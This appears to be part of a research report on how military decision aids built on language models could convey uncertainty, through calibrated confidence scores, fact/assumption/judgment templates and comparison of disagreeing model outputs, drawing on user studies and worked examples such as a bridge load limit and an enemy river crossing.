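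A token's probability measures how expected a word is, not how likely a claim is to be true. A model may split its probability between "60 tons" and "sixty tons", even though both give the same load limit. A model that copies a figure from an outdated survey is likely to assign that figure a high probability. In the puzzle task, Poelitz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's token probabilities for the pieces it chose averaged 97%, although only 53% of its choices were right.

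A designer can instead ask the model to state a percentage. When Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one, its confidence in its choices averaged 55%, close to its accuracy. But these percentages separated right choices from wrong ones no better than the token probabilities did, with discrimination of about 0.65 for both.

The score can also be based on how much a model's repeated answers agree, which *MetaFaith* used to estimate confidence. The software then has to recognise when differently worded answers mean the same thing. This method still misses errors like the bridge's load limit because, as *SpanUQ* (2026) points out, it finds the least uncertainty where a model repeats the same false claim in every sample.

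The last method adds a calibrator, a small second model trained on past answers that people or software have marked right or wrong. It uses signals such as token probabilities or the type of claim to estimate the chance that a new answer is right. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one from 7,059 claims and other passages in 150 long answers, keeping 30 of those answers back to test it.

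| Source of the score | Cost | Works with a closed model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost nothing | Only if the developer releases them, which was not the case for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in the puzzle study | Measures wording as well as fact |
| Stated percentage | One more line of output | Yes | May depend more on the prompt than on the answer |
| Agreement among samples | About 20 times the computing for 20 samples | Yes | Misses errors that the model repeats |
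| Separate calibrator | A large set of past answers with known outcomes | Yes, if it uses only signals visible from outside | May not fit new tasks or a new model |

A developer can also train the model itself to state more accurate confidence percentages. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after such training, most of a model's errors carried low confidence. A defence department that rents a closed model would have to ask the developer to do this.

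### Calibration error, and why it is not enough

The usual version of calibration error, known as expected calibration error, groups answers by their stated confidence and gives larger groups more weight.

> calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and share right)

Suppose a decision aid marks 100 answers as follows.

| Score shown | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
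|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. An officer who accepts every answer marked above 85% accepts all 60 answers in the top row, and 15 of them are wrong. That is an error rate of 25%, while the displayed confidence implied 10%. The calibration error understates this gap because it averages in 40 well-calibrated answers that the officer never relied on.

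A score can also be perfectly calibrated without helping the officer decide which answers to check. The aid got 69 of the 100 answers right, so marking every answer 69% would bring the calibration error to zero. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore also reports discrimination, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is 0.5 for the constant score, no better than guessing, and about 0.58 for the original score.

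Relabelling the "90%" answers as "75%" would also remove the calibration error, but discrimination would stay at 0.58 because the answers would still be in the same order. The officer would know that a quarter of those answers are wrong, but not which ones.

Some researchers prefer the Brier score, which rewards both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The original, overconfident display scores 0.222, which is worse than the 0.214 for a display that shows 69% for every answer. The relabelled display scores 0.209.

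### How well recent models judge themselves

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models to answer 200 four-option questions and state the probability that each answer was right. A model that guessed at random and honestly stated 25% would have a Brier score of about 0.188. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test.

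Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the answers right. If it had stated 82.7% every time, its score would have been worse, at 0.143, so its percentages did carry information about which answers were right. But a model could earn a good score partly by recognising the type of question. A quarter of the questions were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and another quarter were calculations that nearly all the models handled well. An officer needs a confidence score that separates right load limits from wrong ones, which look alike.

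Models do much worse on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects. When the test first appeared, the models were right less than 10% of the time, with calibration errors above 80 points. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results from 1 May 2026, in which GPT-5.4 Pro was right 44% of the time with a calibration error of 38 points. The calibration error was 47 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 51 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

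These figures come from a version of calibration error that squares the gaps before averaging, so large gaps count for more. The organisers also accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, which favours questions that models get wrong with confidence. Even so, the contrast with *ConfidenceBench* suggests that good calibration on ordinary questions does not guarantee good calibration on hard ones. Developers have released newer models since May, and a unit would need to test the model it uses on the kinds of questions it asks.

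### What people do with a percentage

Even a well-calibrated score may not improve decisions. Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people online to predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered first and could then switch to a model's prediction. Some saw a score in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one", and the researchers had checked that these scores matched the model's accuracy.

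People who saw the scores switched to the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, as a designer would hope, but their final accuracy did not improve. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so those who rejected a doubtful prediction had no better answer of their own. Each of the eight versions of the task had only nine participants, so the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

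*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), whose lead author works at the US Army Research Laboratory, reports an experiment in which 445 civilians received a model's predictions about income, credit and school results. People who also saw the model's uncertainty made more accurate decisions than people who saw only its prediction, and a second experiment found similar benefits with several display formats. The researchers had used the known answers to verify the quality of the uncertainty estimates before showing them, so the result shows the benefit of very good estimates. They caution that this method can't be used in the field, where the answers are unknown.

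*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested miscalibrated confidence scores on 126 people recruited online. Participants identified the city in photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco, saw a model's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The model was right 70% of the time in every group, but its confidence scores averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

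People took wrong advice at a rate of 41% with overconfident scores, compared with 28% with calibrated scores. With underconfident scores, the rate of rejecting right advice rose by about 10 points. People's accuracy improved over their first answers by 11.9 points with calibrated scores, 7.2 points with overconfident scores and 6.5 points with underconfident scores. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident model noticed that its scores were too high.

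Li and colleagues then told a new set of 126 people whether their model's scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. About three-quarters now recognised a miscalibrated model. Among people using the overconfident model, the rate of taking wrong advice fell to 32%, but they rejected more right advice, and their accuracy gain stayed about the same. They trusted the predictions less because they had learned that the percentages were wrong, although the predictions were as accurate as before. A warning that "scores may be too high" could therefore have the same effect as the warning banner in the worked example.

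Li and colleagues called a model well calibrated if its average score matched its accuracy. A model that was right 69% of the time would pass this test by showing 69% for every answer. Their experiment therefore shows the harm of setting scores too high or too low overall, but not how much people gain from scores that help them tell wrong answers from right ones. It also distorted scores by ten points, much less than the gaps between confidence and accuracy that models show on very hard questions.

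### Percentages, levels, colours and marked passages

A display can show the same doubt in several forms. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot of a right or wrong answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with one of several displays, which they call factuality indicators, or with none. The indicators were a high or low confidence label, a more prominent label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for the answer's sources, and icons with matching wording.

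The indicators had small effects. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated answers with high-confidence indicators 3.77 and those with low-confidence indicators 3.62. The average rating for low confidence was still on the accurate side of the scale, even though someone who took "30%" literally would expect the answer to be wrong. The effect didn't differ detectably between right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues measured opinions about a stranger's conversation, not whether people would act on the answer.

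Their interviews with eight users suggest why a percentage has so little effect. Some read it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One took high confidence to mean the software had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". An officer who believed this would be less likely to call the engineers about a bridge marked 85% than about one with no score.

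Villavicencio and colleagues counted how often people accepted wrong answers. They gave 192 graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, along with answers from a small version of GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no confidence score. Another saw a red bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. Others saw either a diagram with a percentage for each reasoning step or the text with less probable words shaded darker red. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

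| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 47% | 82% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 56% | 77% |
| Percentage for each reasoning step | 51% | 82% |
| Shaded words | 58% | 88% |

None of the displays made people accept fewer wrong answers. Shading words significantly raised overall agreement with the model, perhaps because the many unshaded words made the rest of the answer look sound. The differences between the displays in final accuracy, and in how well people told right answers from wrong ones, could be due to chance. Percentages on reasoning steps also made people check less. People clicked links on about 32% of questions with these percentages, compared with 56% when there was no score. They seem to have examined the diagram instead of the evidence.

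The shading was based on token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram were based on stated percentages, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of colour. The researchers adjusted the percentages for the reasoning steps with an existing calibration method, but they did not pick answers whose scores were good, because they wanted to reflect how current methods behave. The result is therefore a fair guide to what happens when a designer adds an untested score to an existing aid, but a weaker guide to the effect of a good score.

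Marking passages may be more useful when the reader has a long text and little time. Mei and colleagues asked 18 students to check a long machine-written answer before handing it to a teammate, and allowed them only five checks. Staff officers work under similar conditions. One version of the software labeled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other version, U-Lens, marked specific words, passages and relations between claims, ranked them by how doubtful they were, and explained what might be wrong with each.

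With the sentence labels, participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on correct claims. With U-Lens, they used 0.13, and they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged the claims they checked correctly 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. U-Lens added explanations and suggested actions as well as finer marks, so the improvement may not come from the marks.

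The drawback is that people stop reading the unmarked text. One participant said there was "no way" they would check an unmarked sentence, and another admitted to not reading the unmarked parts carefully. *SpanUQ* gives the same warning and advises designers to avoid any convention that implies someone has verified unmarked text. Mei and colleagues did not report how many errors remained in the unmarked text, which is the figure a commander would most need.

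Across these studies, an inflated percentage clearly made people accept more wrong answers, and neither a bar nor shaded words made them accept fewer. None of the studies tested whether people accept fewer errors when shown coarse confidence levels, or marked passages in a long text, than when shown no marks. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject right answers. The displays may matter less than the user's other evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI partner, found that confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer.

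### Recalibrating a score in a hospital

*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) illustrates the kind of error a calibrator can fix. The study asked a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict from hospital records which of 300 patients would develop acute kidney injury. Given four worked examples, the model was right for 68.3% of the patients but stated a confidence of about 0.937 for every one, giving a calibration error of 0.254. Without the examples, it did no better than guessing and still stated 0.856. Its stated confidence therefore depended on the prompt rather than the patient.

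The researchers also had a conventional statistical model trained on 8,000 other hospital admissions. They built calibrators that estimated the chance that the language model was right by comparing the two models' confidence and the patient details each treated as important.

| Score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's stated confidence | 0.254 | 0.53 |
| Simple calibrator | 0.043 | 0.55 |
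| More complex calibrator | 0.080 | 0.71 |

The simple calibrator had the lowest calibration error, but its scores barely separated right predictions from wrong ones, much like the constant 69%. The more complex calibrator had a higher error but was far more useful to a doctor deciding which predictions to doubt, so a buyer who compared only calibration errors would have chosen the less useful one.

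The repair depended on the conventional model, which was right for 82.3% of the patients and so was the better predictor anyway. A headquarters may have a similar check for fuel consumption, because ordinary planning software can calculate a figure to compare with the draft's, but it has none for the enemy's intentions.

### Why a military calibrator is hard to build

A calibrator needs past answers with known outcomes, and a headquarters has few. If engineers have checked 20 of an aid's bridge load limits and found 15 right, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 53% to 89%. With 60 checked and 45 right, the range is still 63% to 84%. Mei and colleagues got thousands of labels from an AI model that searched the web, but information on the current state of a bridge behind the front line is rarely online.

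The outcomes a headquarters does learn are also a biased sample. If the staff rejects a draft route, no convoy tests it, and nobody finds out whether the draft's estimate was right. The calibrator would then learn mostly from drafts that looked good enough to accept.

Accuracy measured on an exercise in familiar terrain, with complete maps and working communications, may not hold in a new theatre. The software also changes. The Defense Department added two models to GenAI.mil on a single day in August 2026, and a calibrator fitted to one model may not work for another.

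An adversary can also make the confidence score wrong on purpose. For example, an enemy battalion can leave decoys at a crossing and send false radio traffic. If the deception works, the reports agree with each other, as do the model's repeated answers, and the score is highest where the claim is false. Past data would help only if it included similar deceptions, and the enemy would have reason to change its methods.

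Finally, some claims can't be checked for months, if ever. A staff may learn by morning whether the battalion left the crossing but never learn whether the enemy commander had intended to defend it. Even a known outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a single forecast, because a withdrawal with a 60% chance of happening won't happen 40% of the time. A calibrator for forecasts needs many comparable cases, and by the time a unit has collected them, the war may have changed too much for them to apply.

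These obstacles are much smaller for facts that specialists can look up. Engineers could check a few hundred load limits from old drafts and mark each one right or wrong, without waiting for a convoy to test them. A calibrator for such claims is feasible, as long as the unit repeats the check whenever the model or its reference library changes.

### What to show when the score is flawed

Designers can show the flawed percentage anyway, because scores that are too high or too low can still rank claims usefully. In the example of 100 answers, an officer with time for 40 checks would find about 12 errors by choosing at random and 16 by checking everything marked 60%. However, most participants in the experiment by Li and colleagues took the scores at face value, and when told the scores were unreliable, they rejected good advice. Warren and colleagues suggest erring towards low scores, since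 people lose more trust after a confident error, but underconfident scores did as much harm as overconfident ones in the photograph task.

A coarse level such as "high" avoids false precision, and it takes less data to test because a unit can pool all its "high" answers. But a quarter of the answers scored at 90% are still wrong when the score is relabeled "high", and participants in the screenshot experiment trusted answers with a level slightly more than those with a percentage. A level might work better if it named an action, such as "check with the engineers". Users couldn't mistake that for a measurement, and it fits how some interviewees said they would use a score, to decide how much checking to do themselves.

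The aid could instead show its track record for the type of task, for example "Engineers checked 40 load limits in October and found 31 right." Anyone can understand this, and a unit can produce it without access to the model. Officers would probably act on it, since the West Point cadets responded even to a label about how well tested the adviser was. Poelitz and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a model's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did. A track record can show that load limits need more checking than consumption tables, but it can't show which bridges' load limits need the most checking.

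Hiding the confidence score is most justified when a test finds discrimination near 0.5. A score like the hospital model's 0.937 makes both right and wrong answers seem more credible. Li and colleagues object that hiding scores gives up the benefits of communicating uncertainty, but this is true only if the scores contain some information about that uncertainty. Without a score, however, the officer may judge an answer by how well it reads, so the aid should at least show the source and date of each important figure.

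The choice should therefore depend on how the scores perform when tested on the kind of claim the unit handles. A percentage is worth showing only after hundreds of checked answers have confirmed that it matches how often the model is right and that it separates right answers from wrong ones. If the scores rank claims usefully but the percentages are unreliable, an instruction to check the lowest-ranked claims is safer. For most other factual claims, a track record is the better default because it reports only counted results. A forecast about the northern crossing has no such record, and the commander would learn more from reading that nobody has found ten of the vehicles than from seeing "70%".

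## Templates that separate facts, assumptions and judgments

A template can show whether a sentence states a fact, an assumption or a judgment, which a confidence score does not. A fact here is something somebody reported, an assumption is something the staff suppose so that planning can continue, and a judgment is something the writer inferred from other claims. An officer can trace a reported fact to its source, has to send someone to find out about an assumption, and can test a judgment only by following the reasoning.

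Fluent prose mixes facts, assumptions and judgments. An invented enemy estimate might read, "With its last ten vehicles gone from the western woods, the battalion that began moving east at 0540 is abandoning the northern crossing." A drone reported the movement at 0540, so that part is fact. Nobody saw the ten vehicles leave, so their departure is an assumption. The claim that the battalion is abandoning the crossing is a judgment inferred from both. Most readers accept the assumption because it is in an opening phrase, and a sceptical reader will probably question the judgment instead.

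A template with separate fields for what was reported, assumed and judged requires the software to split a sentence that mixes them. A report of ten vehicles, for example, then gets its own line, with a space beside it for the source.

### What planners mean by a fact and an assumption

Army staffs already sort claims in roughly this way. The U.S. Army field manual FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), includes a template for running estimates, which *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2* (Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, Center for Army Lessons Learned, 2024) reproduces. The template puts facts and assumptions together in one paragraph, so a decision aid that copied it exactly would not separate them.

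Military definitions of a fact vary in strictness. The Fivecoat Consulting Group's *Facts and Assumptions (#45)*, which applies military planning to business, says a fact may be a statement "considered to be true at the time". Joint doctrine, which covers operations by more than one service, is stricter and requires "a statement of information known to be true", as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*. According to Marshall (2011), in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, the doctrine's example is the verified location of a friendly or enemy force.

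Under the looser definition, the bridge's 60-ton limit counts as a fact because the logistics staff considered the March survey true. Under the stricter one, it doesn't count until the engineers confirm it. Software should follow the stricter definition, because a model that finds a figure in a file has no other information about the bridge.

Definitions of an assumption agree more closely. An assumption is a supposition about the present or future that planners treat as true, without proof, so that they can finish the estimate and the commander can decide. *MDMP & Risk* (Barton, 2025), an Army major's article on the service's planning process, restates the doctrinal tests. A critical assumption should be likely to be true and necessary for continued planning, and the staff should try to turn it into a fact by requesting information or tasking someone to collect it. The Marine Corps adds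 that planners must not assume away anything the enemy is able to do, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web*.

Assumptions therefore require follow-up that facts do not. Marine Corps University's *3-21 Assumptions* teaches planners to record assumptions, track whether events confirm them, and send them to the higher headquarters so that its commander understands the risk. The course keeps assumptions out of operation orders on the grounds that an assumption becomes a risk once the operation starts.

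ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203, 2015) similarly requires analysts to distinguish intelligence information from assumptions and judgments. It defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and should explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong.

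The directive uses "information" where planners use "facts", and "information" is the better label for a decision aid. Under the heading "Information", the line about the bridge would read "The March survey gives a limit of 60 tons", which shows the officer which survey to check. Under "Facts", the line would probably omit the survey and read "The bridge carries 60 tons".

### How the software fills the fields

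The software has to extract the claims, find a basis for each, label it, and leave the basis empty if the search finds nothing. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version of most of this, built for scientists who ask a model questions about research papers.

PaperTrail extracts claims from the papers in advance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro goes through each paper paragraph by paragraph, with ten sample claims to imitate. Under its instructions, each claim must make one checkable assertion, agree with the text, and make sense out of context. The last requirement matters a good deal in an enemy estimate, since "they left before dawn" is useless on its own. When a user asks a question, the model writes an ordinary answer in response to one request, then splits that answer into claims and evidence in response to another.

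The software then picks out the claims in the papers that bear on the question, and the model pairs them with the claims in the answer. A separate program scores how similar the answer's evidence is to the papers' text and flags anything below 0.55 as possibly unsupported. Martin-Boyle and colleagues set this lenient threshold after trials on five examples, partly to avoid showing users too many alerts. But similarity is a weak test for numbers. Two sentences that put a bridge's limit at 60 tons and 30 tons are almost identical, so the wrong one might well score above the threshold.

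PaperTrail does not label claims as facts or assumptions, and a military template would have to add that step. The right label depends on the basis for a claim, which can't be determined from the draft's wording alone. For example, "The other ten vehicles left before dawn" is a report if a patrol watched them go and an assumption if nobody did. The software therefore has to search for a claim's basis before labeling it, and place the claim under "Reported" only if it has found a report that states it.

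Developers can make a model return its answer in a schema, a fixed set of named fields, as PaperTrail does. Every claim then has a field for its basis, but the schema doesn't guarantee that a basis exists. If the field can't be left blank, the model has to write something there even when it has no basis. A safer schema includes an entry such as "none found in the files searched". This is clearer than an empty field, which can mean either that the model made the claim up or that the right document was missing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that PaperTrail's users could not easily tell which was the case.

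PaperTrail's method recovered 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked in 50 biomedical abstracts. It recovered 62% of the reference claims in 50 paragraphs from another collection, but an older language model had written those claims, so some of the misses may be errors in the reference. Even at 88%, the template would omit about one claim in eight, and an officer who read only the template would not know it was missing.

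These figures measure how well the software finds claims, not how well it would label them. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of labelling. Suppose an estimate contains 80 reports, 10 assumptions and 10 judgments. Software that labels every claim "Reported" would be 80% accurate, and software that is 95% accurate could still label half the assumptions "Reported". Buyers should therefore ask what share of assumptions the software labels "Reported". In *Trust but Verify*, a study of language models in military decisions, Air Force officer Perry (2026) finds gaps in how existing test suites measure transparency and accountability, and calls for research on standard metrics such as an "Attribution Traceability Score".

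### An enemy estimate in three fields

Suppose a decision aid drafts this paragraph about the northern crossing:

> A drone observed 20 armoured vehicles leaving the northern crossing on the eastern road at 0540. The battalion's other ten vehicles left before dawn by the forest track. Radio traffic fell by half after 0600. The enemy brigade will keep its reserve in the south until tomorrow. The battalion is withdrawing, and the crossing will be undefended by nightfall.

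Every sentence has the same confident tone. Sorted correctly, the paragraph looks like this:

| Claim | Field | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 armoured vehicles left on the eastern road at 0540. | Reported | Drone report, 0540 |
| Radio traffic fell by half after 0600. | Reported | Radio intercept log |
| The other ten vehicles left before dawn by the forest track. | Assumed | None found in the files searched |
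| The enemy brigade will keep its reserve in the south until tomorrow. | Assumed | None found in the files searched |
| The battalion is withdrawing. | Judged | Both reports and the assumption about the ten vehicles |
| The crossing will be undefended by nightfall. | Judged | The judgment above and both assumptions |

The case for an undefended crossing now looks much weaker. Cloud hides the western woods from drones, so the intelligence officer can ask for a foot patrol. An officer who applies the Marine Corps test would reject the line about the ten vehicles outright, because it assumes away the only force that could still defend the crossing.

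Suppose the software mistakenly files the ten vehicles under "Reported" and cites the 0540 drone report as the basis. The entry looks sound because the report exists and describes the same battalion on the same morning, but the report mentions only the 20 vehicles on the road.

The staff sends patrols to check assumptions but not facts. The only assumption left on the list is about the reserve, so the patrol goes south and nobody checks the woods. The commander reads that all 30 vehicles have left and sends the bridging engineers to the river at dusk, ahead of the tanks. If the ten vehicles are still in the woods, the engineers may encounter them before the tanks arrive.

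A template with wrong labels can be worse than plain prose. A careful reader of the original paragraph might have asked who saw the vehicles leave. In the template, the same false sentence has the wrong label and a real document beside it, which make that question seem already answered.

Filing a fact as an assumption does less harm than the reverse. If the software filed the drone's sighting as an assumption, the staff would waste some time confirming it. But many such mistakes would fill the assumptions field with things the staff already knows, and officers would stop reading it.

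### Full fields and missing assumptions

A model can also invent entries to fill a form. If the template asks for three assumptions, the model will probably supply three, even if the plan depends on fewer. Barton complains that human staffs already list many things that are merely likely to be true, and would keep only assumptions that could make the plan much harder or open up an opportunity. A model that adds "the weather will remain stable" to every estimate makes this problem worse, and the extra entries make the line about the ten vehicles harder to notice.

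Invented sources are easier to catch, because the software can reject any basis that doesn't link to a document in its files. That would stop a made-up patrol report, but not the mistake in the example, where the drone report was real but didn't support the claim. An officer can find that error only by opening the report, so the template should show each claim beside the exact words it relies on.

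The most important assumption may not be in the draft. The Lateral Lens' *Assumption-Based Planning*, a blog account of a method for testing plans, says the assumptions people find easy to state are usually not the most important ones. The paragraph about the crossing rests on the unstated assumption that the enemy did not stage the departure for the drone to see. If the enemy did stage it, both reports are accurate but the judgment is wrong. Software that only sorts sentences would miss this assumption because no sentence states it. A designer could add a separate step that prompts the model to list what else would have to be true for each judgment to hold, though the answers would need the same pruning.

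A completed template looks thorough, so an officer who sees every field filled may assume that somebody has done the thinking the fields were meant to prompt. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite earlier research in which presenting the reasons for advice as a formal argument, with its data and possible rebuttals, strengthened some kinds of trust in the adviser. The added trust is harmless if the argument is good, but a model can lay out a bad argument just as neatly.

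### Lower trust and unchanged editing

In the PaperTrail experiment, by contrast, the structured interface lowered trust. One panel held a draft to edit, another held the chat, and a third listed the papers' claims that were relevant to the user's question. Claims in the model's answer appeared on teal cards and omitted claims on red ones, with a bar showing the share covered. The comparison version worked more like commercial chatbots, with highlighted sentences that users could click to see the source passage.

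Martin-Boyle and colleagues recruited scientists and engineers at NASA and analysed results from 26 of them, nearly all with advanced degrees. Each person used both versions, one per task, with a suggested limit of about 20 minutes. In one task, they edited a 300-word machine draft comparing four papers on Mars exploration. In the other, they edited a draft defending one of those papers against critics.

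| | Source highlighting | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the machine's draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the falls in trust and usability were statistically significant. Participants trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, yet they left about as much of its draft in place. With source highlighting, people who trusted the model more tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, there was almost no correlation between trust and editing (0.06).

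Lack of time probably explains part of this. More than half of the participants mentioned it, and the software took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One said the time limit led to more dependence on the AI and less checking. Participants also found the screen cluttered.

The measure of reliance is crude, though, because it is based on how much of the draft's wording survived. Someone who corrected a single false number would score close to 1, and someone who rewrote every sentence but kept all the errors would score low. The researchers planted no errors and did not grade the final texts, so the experiment can't show whether PaperTrail helped people remove mistakes or whether their trust was already too high. Martin-Boyle and colleagues add that some people may have left the text alone because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of any problem.

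They also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who rushed through without using the interface. This was reasonable in a test of the interface, but it removed some of the people who had probably relied on the draft most, and a headquarters can't exclude officers who rush.

The NASA engineers who used PaperTrail were editing technical drafts under time pressure, so they resemble staff officers more than most volunteers in decision-aid research do. But they were reading about unfamiliar work with nothing at stake, and PaperTrail showed them which claims had support without separating facts from assumptions. A trial for military use would give officers estimates in which some assumptions are wrongly labeled "Reported". It would count how many of these they catch, how many plans rely on them, and how many sound reports they needlessly send back.

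A staff template could also make doubts easier to act on than PaperTrail did. A scientist who doubted a claim in PaperTrail had to work out what to write instead, but Army doctrine already directs staff to ask someone to check a doubtful assumption. A button beside each assumption could write that request, so that officers can act on a doubt in seconds. The software could also quiz officers on the assumptions before it accepts the draft.

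### What the commander sees first

Villanueva and colleagues report that commanders often leave meetings without the knowledge they need to decide, because staffs present raw data without analysis. They partly blame estimate formats that list facts and assumptions first and conclusions last, and propose a format that opens with assessments, conclusions and recommendations. In their example, if 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, the staff should give the commander the nine and keep the other numbers ready for anyone who wants to check.

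The comparison works only if all the numbers are known. If the four is a guess, the commander needs to hear that along with the nine. A decision aid can do this by putting the judgment first and the assumption it depends on directly below, with the reports one click away:

> **Judgment:** The northern crossing will be undefended by nightfall.  
> **Assumption this depends on:** The ten armoured vehicles last known to be at the crossing have left. No report confirms this.  
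> **If the assumption is wrong:** Up to ten armoured vehicles may still be defending the crossing.

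## Showing disagreeing model outputs side by side

A template exposes a doubtful claim only if the software looks up the claim's basis correctly. A designer can also get a second answer and show the officer where it differs from the first. If one draft gives the bridge a load limit of 60 tons and another gives 30, at least one is wrong, and the officer can see that the load limit needs checking with the engineers without knowing anything about bridges.

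Showing model outputs side by side works only if the answers differ where one of them is wrong and the officer responds by checking the claim, not just by trusting the software less. Experiments give reason to doubt that either condition holds.

### Ways to get a second answer

An officer can already compare several models' answers to the same question on GenAI.mil, which offers models from three companies. Software can automate that comparison or look for disagreement in other ways.

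| Variant | How it works | Why it might miss the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Several models | Models from different developers answer the same question | They may all read the March survey |
| Repeated samples | One model answers the same question many times | It may answer 60 tons every time |
| Second opinion | Another person or model judges the claim, either always or on request | The second adviser may know no more about the bridge |
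| Opposing argument | A model receives an instruction to argue against the draft | It will object to sound claims too, so an objection is not a sign of error |
| Contradictions within one answer | Software looks for statements in the draft that can't all be true | The draft may use 60 tons throughout |

Two complete drafts side by side would double the officer's reading, and many of the differences would be differences of wording. It is more practical to split both drafts into claims, match the claims on the same subject, and show only those that conflict:

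> **Bridge load limit**  
> Draft A: 60 tons (engineers' March survey)  
> Draft B: 30 tons (engineers' September survey)

The dates nearly settle the matter here, but no document establishes whether the enemy battalion intends to defend the northern crossing. If one draft predicts a withdrawal and another an attack, the disagreement gives the commander a second possibility to plan for but doesn't show which draft is wrong.

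### How much agreement proves

Suppose two models are each right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not make the other more likely to be wrong, both are wrong on 4 questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 100) and both are right on 64. They agree on 68 questions and are wrong on 5.9% of those.

Models that learned from similar text tend to make similar mistakes, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, where *p* is each model's error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors:

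> share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

With a correlation of 0.5, the two models are both wrong on 12 questions (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12) and both right on 72, so 14.3% of their shared answers are wrong.

| Correlation of errors | Agree, right | Agree, wrong | Disagree | Shared answers that are wrong | First model's 20 errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 4 | 32 | 5.9% | 16 |
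| 0.25 | 68 | 8 | 24 | 10.5% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 12 | 16 | 14.3% | 8 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 0 |

When the models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so in this example the first model is wrong in half of the disagreements at any correlation below 1. Correlated errors make disagreements rarer and make it more common for both models to give the same wrong answer, but a disagreement is no less informative when it does occur.

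Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models with downloadable weights judge claims from five datasets as true or false. The correlation among the models' written verdicts on false claims averaged about 0.25. How much this correlation matters depends on the material. Of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted, less than 3% were false for curated factual statements, compared with between 8% and 37% for three harder datasets.

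The researchers also trained simple classifiers to judge the claims from the models' internal activity. Disagreement between two of these classifiers exposed only about 40% of the more accurate one's errors.

Mixing models from different developers helped little. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for models from different families than for models from the same family. Accuracy matters more. Two models that are each right 90% of the time are both wrong on 7.3% of questions even if their errors correlate at 0.7, while two that are each right 80% of the time are both wrong on 12% at a correlation of 0.5. A defence department choosing a second model should therefore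 look first for an accurate one. It should also test the two models together, since the share of false claims that both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs.

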